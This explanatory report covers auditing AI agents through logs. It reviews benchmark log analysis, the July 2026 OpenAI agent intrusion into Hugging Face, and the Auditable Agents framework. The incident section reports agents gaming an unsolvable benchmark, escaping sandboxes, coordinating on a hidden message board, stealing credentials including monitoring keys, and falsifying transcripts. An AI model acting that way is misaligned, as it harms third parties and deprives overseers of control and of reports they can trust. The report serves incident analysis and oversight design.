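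Their main example, τ-Bench Airline, is close to the retailer's situation. It tests customer-service agents, which talk to a simulated customer, look up and change bookings in a database, and have to follow the airline's written policy. The researchers examined runs by 13 models. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. They then had two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each run's instructions, log and answer alongside the official answer and judge whether the run deserved to pass. They checked the results by hand.

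They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous. The other eight had faults in the database or the grading.

The researchers measured reliability with a score called pass^5, which estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task five times out of five. If an agent succeeded in *cᵢ* of *nᵢ* attempts at task *i*, and there are *T* tasks, then

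pass^5 = (1/*T*) Σ C(*cᵢ*, 5) / C(*nᵢ*, 5),

where C(*a*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from *a*. The measure is strict. An agent that succeeds at a task nine times in ten has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

When the researchers removed the 25 faulty tasks, the models' average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. If every task counts equally, these figures imply that the models averaged 1.6% on the removed tasks, which made up half the total. Removing half the tasks when almost no model passes them would nearly double the average whether they were faulty or just difficult. The evidence that they were faulty comes from the hand check and from an earlier study by another group, which had found many of the same faults. The researchers needed the logs for this work because a broken task and a very hard one produce the same pattern of failures in the scores.

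The researchers also looked at 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A retailer comparing only the scores would have missed this difference.

#### Whether a model can be trusted to read the logs

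The paper answers several objections. One is that evaluators should just build better benchmarks, and the researchers reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. A more serious objection is that log analysis creates another evaluation problem. Long logs need a language model to read them, the model follows complicated instructions, and somebody then has to evaluate its analysis. The process is also expensive, and an evaluator with a fixed budget might learn more from extra runs or extra tasks.

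Kirgis and colleagues reply that they claim only that log analysis provides valuable information at a reasonable cost, not that it solves evaluation. They argue that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read logs well, because looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They also expect reading a few logs closely to be worth more than additional runs.

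The reply is convincing for narrow questions such as "Did the agent give a refund that the policy forbids?", which has a definite answer that a person can check against the log. It is weaker for open questions such as "What went wrong here?", which is close to the task in TRAIL and Who&When. The researchers seem to accept this distinction, since they tell evaluators to start from a general question, read sample logs, and narrow the question until the criteria are definite. The evaluator should then compare the model's labels with human ones, ideally on logs that nobody used to write the criteria.

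Their method also requires the log to include everything needed to answer the investigator's question. Checking whether an agent cheated, for example, requires the full instructions it received, which may be split between the benchmark, the agent's software and the model's provider. The researchers consider the model's reasoning especially important because it often shows an intention before the agent acts. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's spans do not expose a model's private reasoning, so even full content capture may leave an investigator without it.

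For rare and serious events, Kirgis and colleagues recommend a search that misses as little as possible, followed by a manual check of each result. The amount of checking depends on how many ordinary runs the search wrongly flags. The retailer handled 70,000 tickets in the week before it learned of the fraud. If it used a model to find suspicious runs, and the model wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary ones, staff would have 700 false alarms to read. At five minutes each, this would take 58 hours.

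A search for emails sent to addresses that appear in a ticket but not in the customer table would need no model and would probably return far fewer results. But it would need the tickets' text and the email tool's arguments, which OpenTelemetry traces don't include by default.

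## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: reconstructing what agents did

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a small outside team each reconstructed the attack, but they worked from different records and sometimes reached different conclusions.

The attack began in OpenAI's research environment, not in a console like those Microsoft sells. OpenAI had switched off some of its products' safeguards for the tests. Its investigators could read the models' full reasoning text, which a company that rents a model may never see.

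### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted and many sandboxes shared.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents with these tasks looked for other ways to pass. They left notes for each other in Artifactory, and on 8 July they began using a flaw in it to reach the internet. There they found access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed by mistake.

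Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used those tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run commands on 41 of its production dataset workers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

### Four warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing, and it took the first ones less seriously than it should have.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
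| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alert for a port sweep (a search for open network connections), which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of an administrator-level compromise | Took Artifactory offline, kept its storage, rebuilt it, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
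| 19 July | An alert for unusual identity-related calls by Artifactory's roles | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and investigated |

The responders on 27 June got the diagnosis largely right. They found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. But this finding had not reached the leaders in charge of incident response when OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory eight days later. OpenAI says the board's existence and the significance of the messages "were not apparent" to those leaders at the time.

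The rebuilt Artifactory came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it less than 47 hours later. OpenAI's account lists no further alert until 19 July, by which time the attack on Hugging Face was over.

Agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July. OpenAI describes this activity as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Without it, the company might have taken much longer to learn what the other agents had done.

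### The match on 20 July

Hugging Face had detected the attack itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company uses a language model to sort through its security records, and several signals combined exposed the intrusion. At that point the company knew that an autonomous system had attacked it, but not which model was involved or whose it was.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company seems to have realised that OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

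OpenAI's responders made the connection to Hugging Face three days later. They had preserved files from an account on an outside storage service where the agents kept stolen credentials and other material. Some of the credentials were for Hugging Face, so OpenAI contacted the company to have them replaced. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already revoked them during its own response to the attack. Hugging Face told OpenAI that its investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

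The matching credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public web, where another attacker could have found them too. The hostname was much more specific because it belonged to OpenAI. With all three matches, another explanation was unlikely.

These values served as a correlation identifier, although nobody had designed them to. They were useful only once the companies compared what they had found. It isn't clear when Hugging Face first found the hostname. If it had done so by 17 July, mentioning the hostname to OpenAI might have revealed the connection that day.

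### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary at length. The company recovered about 17,600 attacker actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of more than 160 an hour.

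Much of this record came from a code sandbox run by a third party, a customer of the cloud company Modal. The agents had broken into the sandbox and used it as a base for the attack. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it and matched them to shell commands and to its own logs from the dataset workers and the programming interface. The agents had encrypted many of their payloads, and Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to decipher most of them.

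Without the sandbox's logs, Hugging Face would have had to work mainly from the traces the attack left on its own platform. The figure of 17,600 includes only recovered actions, so the real number is probably higher.

Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety guardrails blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. It advises other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. This is good advice, since a company might otherwise discover during an attack that its analysis tool won't process the evidence.

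Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data left. On 16 July Hugging Face was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data. By 27 July it could say that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym.

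The summary refers to "the agent" in the singular, which may only be shorthand, since the first disclosure described a swarm. But many agents were working through the same outside machine, so its logs would make it hard to tell whether there was one agent or 700.

### One credential for many agents

OpenAI's own records had a similar problem. Many research workloads shared the same Artifactory credential by design, so tracing an action to that credential would have shown that a research workload was responsible, but not which one.

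This probably seemed harmless at first, because every sandbox needed software packages and the credential was meant only for fetching them. But the agents could also use it to leave notes, and in May they used it to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw. In late June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator access with the same credential.

If the log recorded network addresses, an investigator might be able to use them to tell the agents apart. Addresses are less useful when sandboxes are short-lived, because the investigator would also need a record of which agent was in which sandbox at the time.

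OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. This closed one route to administrator access but didn't give each agent an identity. On 9 July, according to OpenAI's timeline, Artifactory issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year.

The agents had the same problem on the board, where they picked their own names but any agent could write under another's. By the end of 13 July, 19 of them had published cryptographic keys and signed a total of 429 messages. For those few messages, a reader could check that the author held a particular key, which OpenAI could not do with the shared credential.

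The obvious remedy is to issue a separate, short-lived credential for each run and log it with the run's identifier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend that each agent have its own keys. With tens of thousands of agents in a single set of tests, software would have to issue and revoke the credentials. This takes some engineering, but much less work than determining afterwards who wrote each of 70,000 messages.

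### The METR and Redwood review

Three outside researchers investigated what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on the six days they spent at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

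The researchers worked mainly from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning. The copy had about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and after piecing them together, the researchers had over 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

#### Checking for missing transcripts

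The researchers nearly had to work from a much less complete sample. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how many were missing, the researchers took random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They found transcripts for three of the 15 messages related to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the supplied transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

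OpenAI then used a simpler search, for any ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The researchers traced another 100 random messages:

- For 93, they found the exact tool call that had written the message.
- For six, they found the agent but not the action.
- For one, they found neither.

They conclude that the agents in their dataset produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The test alone doesn't quite support "well over", because one miss in 100 is also consistent with a true share of about 95%. The result is still a large improvement on 30%, and it came from applying a broader question to the same stored transcripts.

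The test was possible because Artifactory stored each message and the transcript separately recorded the tool call that wrote it. In some cases, the transcript ended too early or a reset of the agent's container had erased part of it. One agent remarked in its reasoning that it had found messages it had apparently written but didn't remember sending. Without the board, nobody could have known that this part of its transcript was missing.

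#### Working out when things happened

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within the available time and computing budget. The researchers therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

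If an agent learned the time at *t₁* and again *n* steps later at *t₂*, the estimated time of the *k*th step in between is

*t₁* + (*k*/*n*)(*t₂* − *t₁*).

If the known times are 10:00 and 10:10, with 20 steps between them, the estimate for the fifth step is 10:02:30. The method assumes that every step takes equally long, so one slow tool call can make the estimate wrong.

The researchers tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to be close together, so the test is weaker evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

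This method is good enough to establish the order of events over several days, but it is often too coarse to match one command to one line in a busy network log. Many of the known times came from web pages that the agents should not have been able to reach, so a transcript from a better-isolated agent might have been harder to date. An ordinary trace, with its timed spans, would have avoided the problem.

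#### Models as investigators

Most transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read them. Here too, OpenAI had to lift the model's restrictions on cybersecurity work before they could make full use of it. The $400,000 works out at about $300 per transcript, although some of it was spent on analysing the message board.

Sol, which read the agents' transcripts for the investigation, had also been used in the attack. About 5% of the agents ran on it, and the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. The researchers found no case of Sol lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also found ordinary mistakes, including one analysis that left out a large amount of data and another that reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose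 transcript it was reading, which could make bad behaviour look more reasonable than it was.

Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers checked what they could by hand. The broad findings look solid because several kinds of evidence support them, but individual anecdotes deserve more caution.

### Which record answered which question

| Question | Records used | Main weakness |
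|---|---|---|
| Was something wrong inside OpenAI? | Network and identity alerts, and Artifactory's users and settings | None of them pointed to Hugging Face |
| Were the two companies investigating the same attack? | Files from the outside account, compared with Hugging Face's findings | It took both companies to make the match |
| What did the agents do on Hugging Face's machines? | Logs from the outside sandbox, matched with Hugging Face's platform logs | Only the recovered actions |
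| Which agents took part? | Board messages, traced to transcripts | Gaps in the transcripts, and some messages on other channels |
| Why did they do it? | Reasoning text and board messages | Readers can interpret them differently |

Reasoning text helps greatly with the last question but still leaves some doubt. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' behaviour that they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents were mostly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a way to compute the expected answers themselves, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they got them.

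OpenAI had the same kind of evidence, but its report describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. In both accounts, the agents were cheating on a test, and different agents may have had different reasons. The reviewers' account is more convincing because it explains why agents that already had the answers kept going.

The three accounts are not fully independent, either. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, and OpenAI supplied all of the reviewers' transcripts. The match on 20 July is the best corroboration, because Hugging Face had replaced the stolen credentials before it knew that OpenAI was involved.

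### Why a transcript needs a second capture point

Agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts that the reviewers evaluated. OpenAI reported on the same day that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts that the reviewers received. But the reviewers say they had the real transcripts, and neither report explains the discrepancy.

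An investigator needs a second capture point that the agent can't control. If the transcript contains a harmless command at 14:02 but the network gateway recorded a large upload in the same minute, the investigator knows something is wrong with the transcript. Exact times should also be recorded, because the comparison is much harder when the time in the transcript is an estimate.

The second record also needs protection. Artifactory's copy of the message board was a valuable check on the transcripts, but agents had gained administrator access to the system by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't make the copy until the 20th. The reviewers saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no successful attempts. They think agents are unlikely to have altered the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

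OpenAI's security monitoring was at risk too. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for its monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to disable or mislead the tool. Still, a monitoring system is less independent than it looks if its keys are kept in the same store as the company's other secrets.

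Signing a log or chaining its entries with hashes helps reveal later changes, but not entries that were false when written. To find those, someone has to compare the agent's transcript with the gateway's log. A company could run a daily script that looks for a sample of the transcript's tool calls in the gateway's log, and for a sample of gateway entries in the transcript. A gateway entry with no matching tool call is the more worrying result, since the agent may have done something that is missing from its transcript.

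### Failures of logging and failures of response

Better logs would probably not have changed the decision on 27 June. The alert worked and the responders found the message board, but the run continued. A port sweep that would be alarming on an office network can look like an agent doing its job in a test of hacking skills. The evidence on 5 July was harder to dismiss, because agents had gained administrator control of a system outside the test. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests two days later.

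All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on weekends, and most of the attack on Hugging Face happened on a Saturday and Sunday. OpenAI doesn't say whether staffing played a part. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI had some of the evidence stored before the attack, but nobody was looking at it. The company had monitored its models' reasoning for years, mainly in the coding agents its own staff used, and had paid less attention to research workloads. The agents in this case wrote very openly about cheating. When OpenAI went back through the stored text from the training runs behind the main model, it found that cheating and probing of the surroundings had increased as training went on.

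The reviewers searched all the agents' transcripts for attempts to alert a person. They found none, although between three and six agents had briefly considered it.

Gaps in logging and monitoring slowed the investigation and made its results less certain. Agents shared a credential, logged actions had no timestamps, resets erased parts of transcripts, and monitoring varied across the research environment. These gaps were probably not the main reason the attack succeeded, since OpenAI had enough information to stop the tests two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

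### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI shut down the research model and its derivatives, and removed Artifactory from the environment where the agents ran. It is restricting network access across its research clusters and moving untrusted code into stronger sandboxes. Several of the other changes concern records and alerts:

- Every research environment will have the same basic monitoring of identity, network and control-plane activity.
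- More sensors on the host machines will look for signs such as an agent gaining extra privileges.
- Automated tests will regularly check whether the controls still work.
- Monitoring of the models' reasoning and tool calls now extends to training and evaluation, with the goal of covering every workload in which a model has tools.

The sensors are a second capture point, as long as agents can't reach them. The automated tests resemble the scheduled checks that would have revealed that Microsoft's audit events were missing.

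OpenAI has also changed its rules for responders. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of an alert from its monitoring, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers, and on clearer rules about who may stop one.

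OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. No outside group has confirmed this, and OpenAI's remedies were outside the scope of the METR and Redwood review. The claim is plausible because the agents' reasoning was so explicit, but OpenAI made it after studying the attack, when it knew what to look for. OpenAI also gives no figure for false alarms, and people soon ignore a monitor that pages them constantly. A future model's reasoning might also be less explicit, which would leave the monitor with only tool calls to check.

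The new rule for paged alerts may matter more than the new monitor. On 27 June OpenAI had an alert, a roughly correct explanation and a person on call, but the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Under the new rule, the teams would have had to pause the run unless they proved within half an hour that the alert was false.

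## Auditable Agents: testing whether a record can settle a question

The researchers who reviewed the attack on Hugging Face discovered that their first set of transcripts lacked most of the relevant ones only by comparing it with the agents' message board. A company would do better to find out before an incident which questions its logs can answer. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of measures for this.

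*Auditable Agents* distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. An agent system is accountable if someone can determine whether it complied with policy and who was responsible for any violation. It is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to make that possible. Auditing is reaching a conclusion from that evidence. The paper's main claim is that no system can be accountable without being auditable, which is close to true by definition. Its useful part is the attempt to define how much evidence is enough.

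### Five parts of a verdict

In this framework an audit should end in a verdict with five parts, and each part depends on a different property of the record.

| Property of the record | What the auditor has to establish | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | The query and the email, with their arguments |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances | Any refusals, retries or approvals before the email went out |
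| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with a stated rule | Whether the rules allowed the export |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | The chain from the mail tool through the agent to the employee |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone has altered the record | Proof that nobody edited the log in the week before the complaints |

Lifecycle coverage is probably the least familiar. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the content, and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell an ordinary message from one the agent reworded to get past the check.

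Any of the five can fail while the other four hold, so the researchers argue that an audit needs all five. They acknowledge that they have not proved the list is complete.

### How to measure a record

The paper's appendix defines the measures. The action coverage rate is the share of the actions that matter for which the record has any information at all:

coverage = recorded relevant actions / all relevant actions.

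Record fidelity is about the detail in those entries. If the record covers *n* relevant actions, and action *i* needs *mᵢ* fields for someone to reconstruct it, of which the record kept *kᵢ*, then

fidelity = (1/*n*) Σ *kᵢ*/*mᵢ*.

The third measure, the policy decidability rate, concerns structural policies, which are rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". The program checks each rule against the record and returns "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". The rate is the share of a company's rules for which it returns "comply" or "violate".

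The researchers measure lifecycle coverage as the share of a run's phases that the record shows. They also measure how much activity the missing phases contained, since a phase could be a single step or a thousand. They measure responsibility as the share of actions for which the record preserves the full chain from the tool back to the person or organisation that started the run.

The retailer could score perfectly on responsibility and still blame the wrong person, because the chain for the export ends with the employee and omits the stranger who wrote the ticket. For outcomes with several causes, Nian and colleagues suggest recording a graph of which components' outputs influenced which others. That graph would at least include the ticket tool, whose output contained the injected paragraph.

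### Ten actions, eight of them in the log

Suppose the support agent takes ten actions relevant to the retailer's rules in one session. To reconstruct an action, an investigator needs five fields: the time, the tool, the arguments, the result and the user. The log has entries for eight of the actions, and each entry records only the time and the tool.

Coverage is 8/10, or 0.8, and fidelity is 2/5, or 0.4. Fidelity is an average over only the eight recorded actions, so the two missing ones don't lower it. The log has 16 of the 50 fields an investigator would want, or 32%.

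The retailer has four rules:

| Rule | Fields needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes a customer's account | Tool | Decidable |
| The agent requests approval before the first refund of a session | Tool, time | Decidable |
| The agent emails only addresses in the customer table | Tool, arguments | Undecidable |
| A query returns no more than ten customers | Tool, result | Undecidable |

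The decidability rate is therefore 0.5. The export of 400 customers' details broke the last two rules, and an investigator could not establish either violation from this log.

The verdicts on the first two rules can still be wrong. Suppose the two actions missing from the log are an account deletion and a request for approval. The log shows no deletion, so a program wrongly reports that the agent complied with the first rule. The log also shows a refund with no earlier request for approval, so the program wrongly reports a violation of the second rule. The decidability rate stays at 0.5 despite both errors.

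If the log loses two of the ten actions at random, it has a 20% chance of losing the deletion. The chance that it keeps the refund but loses the request for approval is (8/10) × (2/9), or about 18%. Real losses are rarely random, though. The faults in Copilot Studio repeatedly affected the same types of event. If a log never captures deletions, the agent will pass the first rule every time.

Nian and colleagues partly guard against this by calling a run auditable only if coverage, fidelity, decidability and the other main measures all reach thresholds the company chooses. But they give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and any coverage threshold below 1 still allows the errors above. Coverage also gives every action the same weight, so a log missing two ticket reads scores the same as one missing a deletion and an approval. A company would be wise to measure coverage separately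 for its most dangerous tools.

Of the two simpler measures, the decidability rate is easier to obtain. A company can work out much of it before deploying an agent, by comparing its rules with the list of fields in its log. To measure coverage, the company needs a second record or scheduled tests like those for Microsoft's missing events.

### A field that nobody recorded

The paper's one formal proposition is that a rule is undecidable if one of the fields it needs is missing from all of the run's action records that could help decide it.

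Checking the retailer's third rule requires the recipient of each email, which is one of the arguments. Without recipients, a log of a million emails is as useless for this rule as a log of eight actions. Nor can such a log be used to check other rules that depend on the recipient, such as a ban on sending invoices to personal accounts or a limit on emails to one address. Adding the recipient could make all these rules checkable and would take very little storage compared with a full transcript.

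The researchers say this is not a deep result, and the proof does little more than apply their definition of "decidable". The result is still a good reason to write the rules first and derive the log's fields from them. Many teams instead keep whatever fields their tracing library supplies.

The converse of the proposition doesn't hold. The proof pools the fields from all the relevant actions, so a field counts as missing only if every action lacks it. If the log kept the recipient of one email out of 50, the proposition would no longer apply, even though the other 49 emails still couldn't be checked.

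The proof can also be too strict. For example, a company's rule might allow emails only to customers and only during office hours. An email sent at midnight breaks the rule whoever received it, but the proof would count the rule as undecidable if the record omitted the recipient. The company can avoid this by splitting the rule in two.

### The 617 security findings

Nian and colleagues support their position with a scan of public code, a test of a gateway, and an experiment in recovering authorship without logs.

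"Auditable Agents" describes a scan of six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan used Agent Audit, a program that searches agents' source code and configuration for weaknesses. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

The researchers acknowledge that these findings measure security and are only a proxy for auditability. They argue that a project with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. Security and auditability are less closely connected than they suggest. A tool that runs any command the model writes is dangerous, but a gateway in front of it may still log every command in full. A well-secured tool may also log nothing. These weaknesses matter most to an auditor when they let the agent access the log.

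*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner whose 57 rules cover problems such as unsafe code execution, exposed passwords and excessive permissions. None of the rules described in the paper checks whether a tool call leaves a log entry. On the paper's own benchmark of 42 known vulnerabilities, the scanner found 40 and raised six false alarms.

It was much noisier on OpenClaw, where a later version produced 680 findings and automatically classified 615 (90%) as likely false positives, Nian and colleagues report in an appendix. Most of these came from permissions that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions, so the share may be quite different for the six projects, but 617 is still not a count of confirmed faults.

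An outside test gives another reason for caution. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three tools on LangFlow, an application for building agents, and counted only vulnerabilities that someone could trigger in a running system. Lv and colleagues' own tool found 11, AgentFuzz found three, and Agent Audit found none. They have a rival product to promote, but they sensibly explain that a scanner that only reads code can't determine whether the model would ever call a vulnerable tool, or whether another safeguard would block the call.

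### A gateway that checks each call first

The second piece of evidence, *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), is more directly about records. It presents a system that holds each tool call until a separate service has checked it.

1. A library inside the agent's software intercepts the model's request for a tool, sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway, and pauses the agent.
2. The gateway extracts every piece of text from the arguments, including text buried in nested structures.
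3. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known attacks, such as database injection and attempts to read password files.
4. It applies the company's own policies and then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review.
5. It adds the decision to a signed log.

In a test of 1,000 calls on a local deployment, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A chart in the same paper gives negligibly different figures. A model call usually takes at least a second, so users would hardly notice the delay. A gateway on a distant server would add network time.

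The gateway blocked all 48 attacks in the test. But the researchers chose the attacks from already documented techniques and tested patterns written for the same sort of techniques, so the result is weaker evidence than it sounds. They acknowledge that the gateway may miss new variants. It could have missed the query in the retailer's attack, for example, because a query for customers in one region is ordinary. One of the 22 patterns matches personal data, including email addresses, so it might have flagged the email with the 400 rows. It might also flag a normal reply to a customer that contains an email address.

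The gateway also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. If the retailer's agent handles 10,000 tickets a day with four tool calls each, that rate would produce 480 false alarms, which would take eight hours to review at a minute each. All six came from database queries that used the word "OR", which resembles a common injection technique. The retailer's rate would therefore depend on how its agent writes queries, and an exception for one tool might remove most of the false alarms.

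The gateway improves the evidence even when it wrongly allows a call. *Auditable Agents* says the gateway records the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. These records cover at least four of the five fields in the retailer's example, and would make it possible to decide whether a call broke the rules on email recipients and query size. The record of who was responsible is less complete, because the gateway captures the immediate caller but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

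Like any control plane in the path of the work, the gateway records only the calls that pass through it. Yuan and colleagues exclude calls that take another route from the threats they consider. If an agent makes such calls, the log will be incomplete, though it will still record the other calls accurately.

### Authorship without logs

Sometimes the only surviving evidence is the text that a group of agents produced, perhaps because someone pasted it into a report. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could still work out which agent wrote which part.

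The method is a watermark. A model writes by choosing one token at a time from a list of likely ones. The agent's software slightly shifts those choices in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key. An auditor who holds all the keys can slide a window along the text, measure which agent's pattern fits best, and look for the places where the best fit changes.

With groups of four to six agents, the watermarking method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. A statistical method that used no watermark and compared the text with a profile of each agent assigned 73–77% correctly. The watermark therefore added 5–12 percentage points, depending on the size and arrangement of the group.

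*Auditable Agents* also reports 21.5–24.5% accuracy "under full identity removal", but this is for a different task, naming the agent responsible for a failure in the Who&When dataset. The model reading the transcript got only 33–54% right on that task even with all the names in place. The lower figure doesn't show that accuracy in identifying authors collapses without names, because the auditor in the first experiment already had no names or logs.

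Without the watermark, the same model scored between 0% and 4.2% on transcripts with the names removed. This comparison overstates the watermark's benefit, because the researchers had replaced every agent's name with the same word, leaving the model almost no way to give the right one. An auditor with a list of the names in a four-agent group would be right 25% of the time by guessing. The experiment is better evidence that the watermark can identify who wrote a passage than that it can identify who caused a failure.

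The method also works only if the agents cooperate and the operator controls how the model chooses tokens, which a company that rents its model often can't do. Rewriting the text weakens the signal, and replacing 10% of the passages with unmarked text lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. The retailer has a single agent whose text was never in doubt, so it could not use a watermark to answer any of its six questions.

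### Whose tools these are

All three tools come from the group that proposed the framework. *Auditable Agents* shares all three of Agent Audit's authors, two of *AEGIS*'s three, and two of the watermark's seven. Nian and colleagues list this overlap first among their limitations and say that outside replication would strengthen their case. The tools are open source, so others can check them.

A bigger weakness is that "Auditable Agents" does not apply its measures to a real system from start to finish. It reports no coverage rate or fidelity score for any deployed agent, even one running behind the paper's own gateway. The experiments support the claim that parts of the solution are practical, but the support for the framework itself is mostly argument.

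"Auditable Agents" offers companies a simple first step, an "Auditability Card" with six questions for the maker of an agent system. Five correspond to the properties in the framework, and the sixth is about what happens when logs are missing. The paper's answer to the sixth for its own gateway is that it has no built-in means of recovery. A company choosing an agent console could reasonably send the same questions to each vendor.

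### Hash chains, signatures and anchors

The framework grades evidence integrity on four levels. At level 0, someone can change the log undetected. At level 1, the log only accepts additions. At level 2, hashes link the log's entries, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

A hash chain works by including the hash of each entry in the next one. Here are three entries from the retailer's log, with made-up hashes that are much shorter than real ones:

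| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the ticket | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | Query customers, region north | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | Email 400 rows to an outside address | 7c20 | e95b |

The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's number, its content and the previous entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a service that authorises agents' tool calls, uses this method.

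Suppose an attacker changes entry 2 to a query for a single customer. When someone recalculates its hash, the result is 51d8 instead of 7c20. The attacker could write 51d8 into entry 2, but entry 3 still contains 7c20, so the chain breaks there. To repair it, the attacker has to recalculate entry 3 as well, which gives a new final hash, say 0b64. The chain is then consistent, so no one can detect the change from the chain alone.

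Digital signatures make it harder to alter a log undetected. The logging software signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker without the secret key can't produce valid signatures for altered entries. But if the key is on the same machine as the log, an attacker who controls the machine may be able to alter entries and sign them again.

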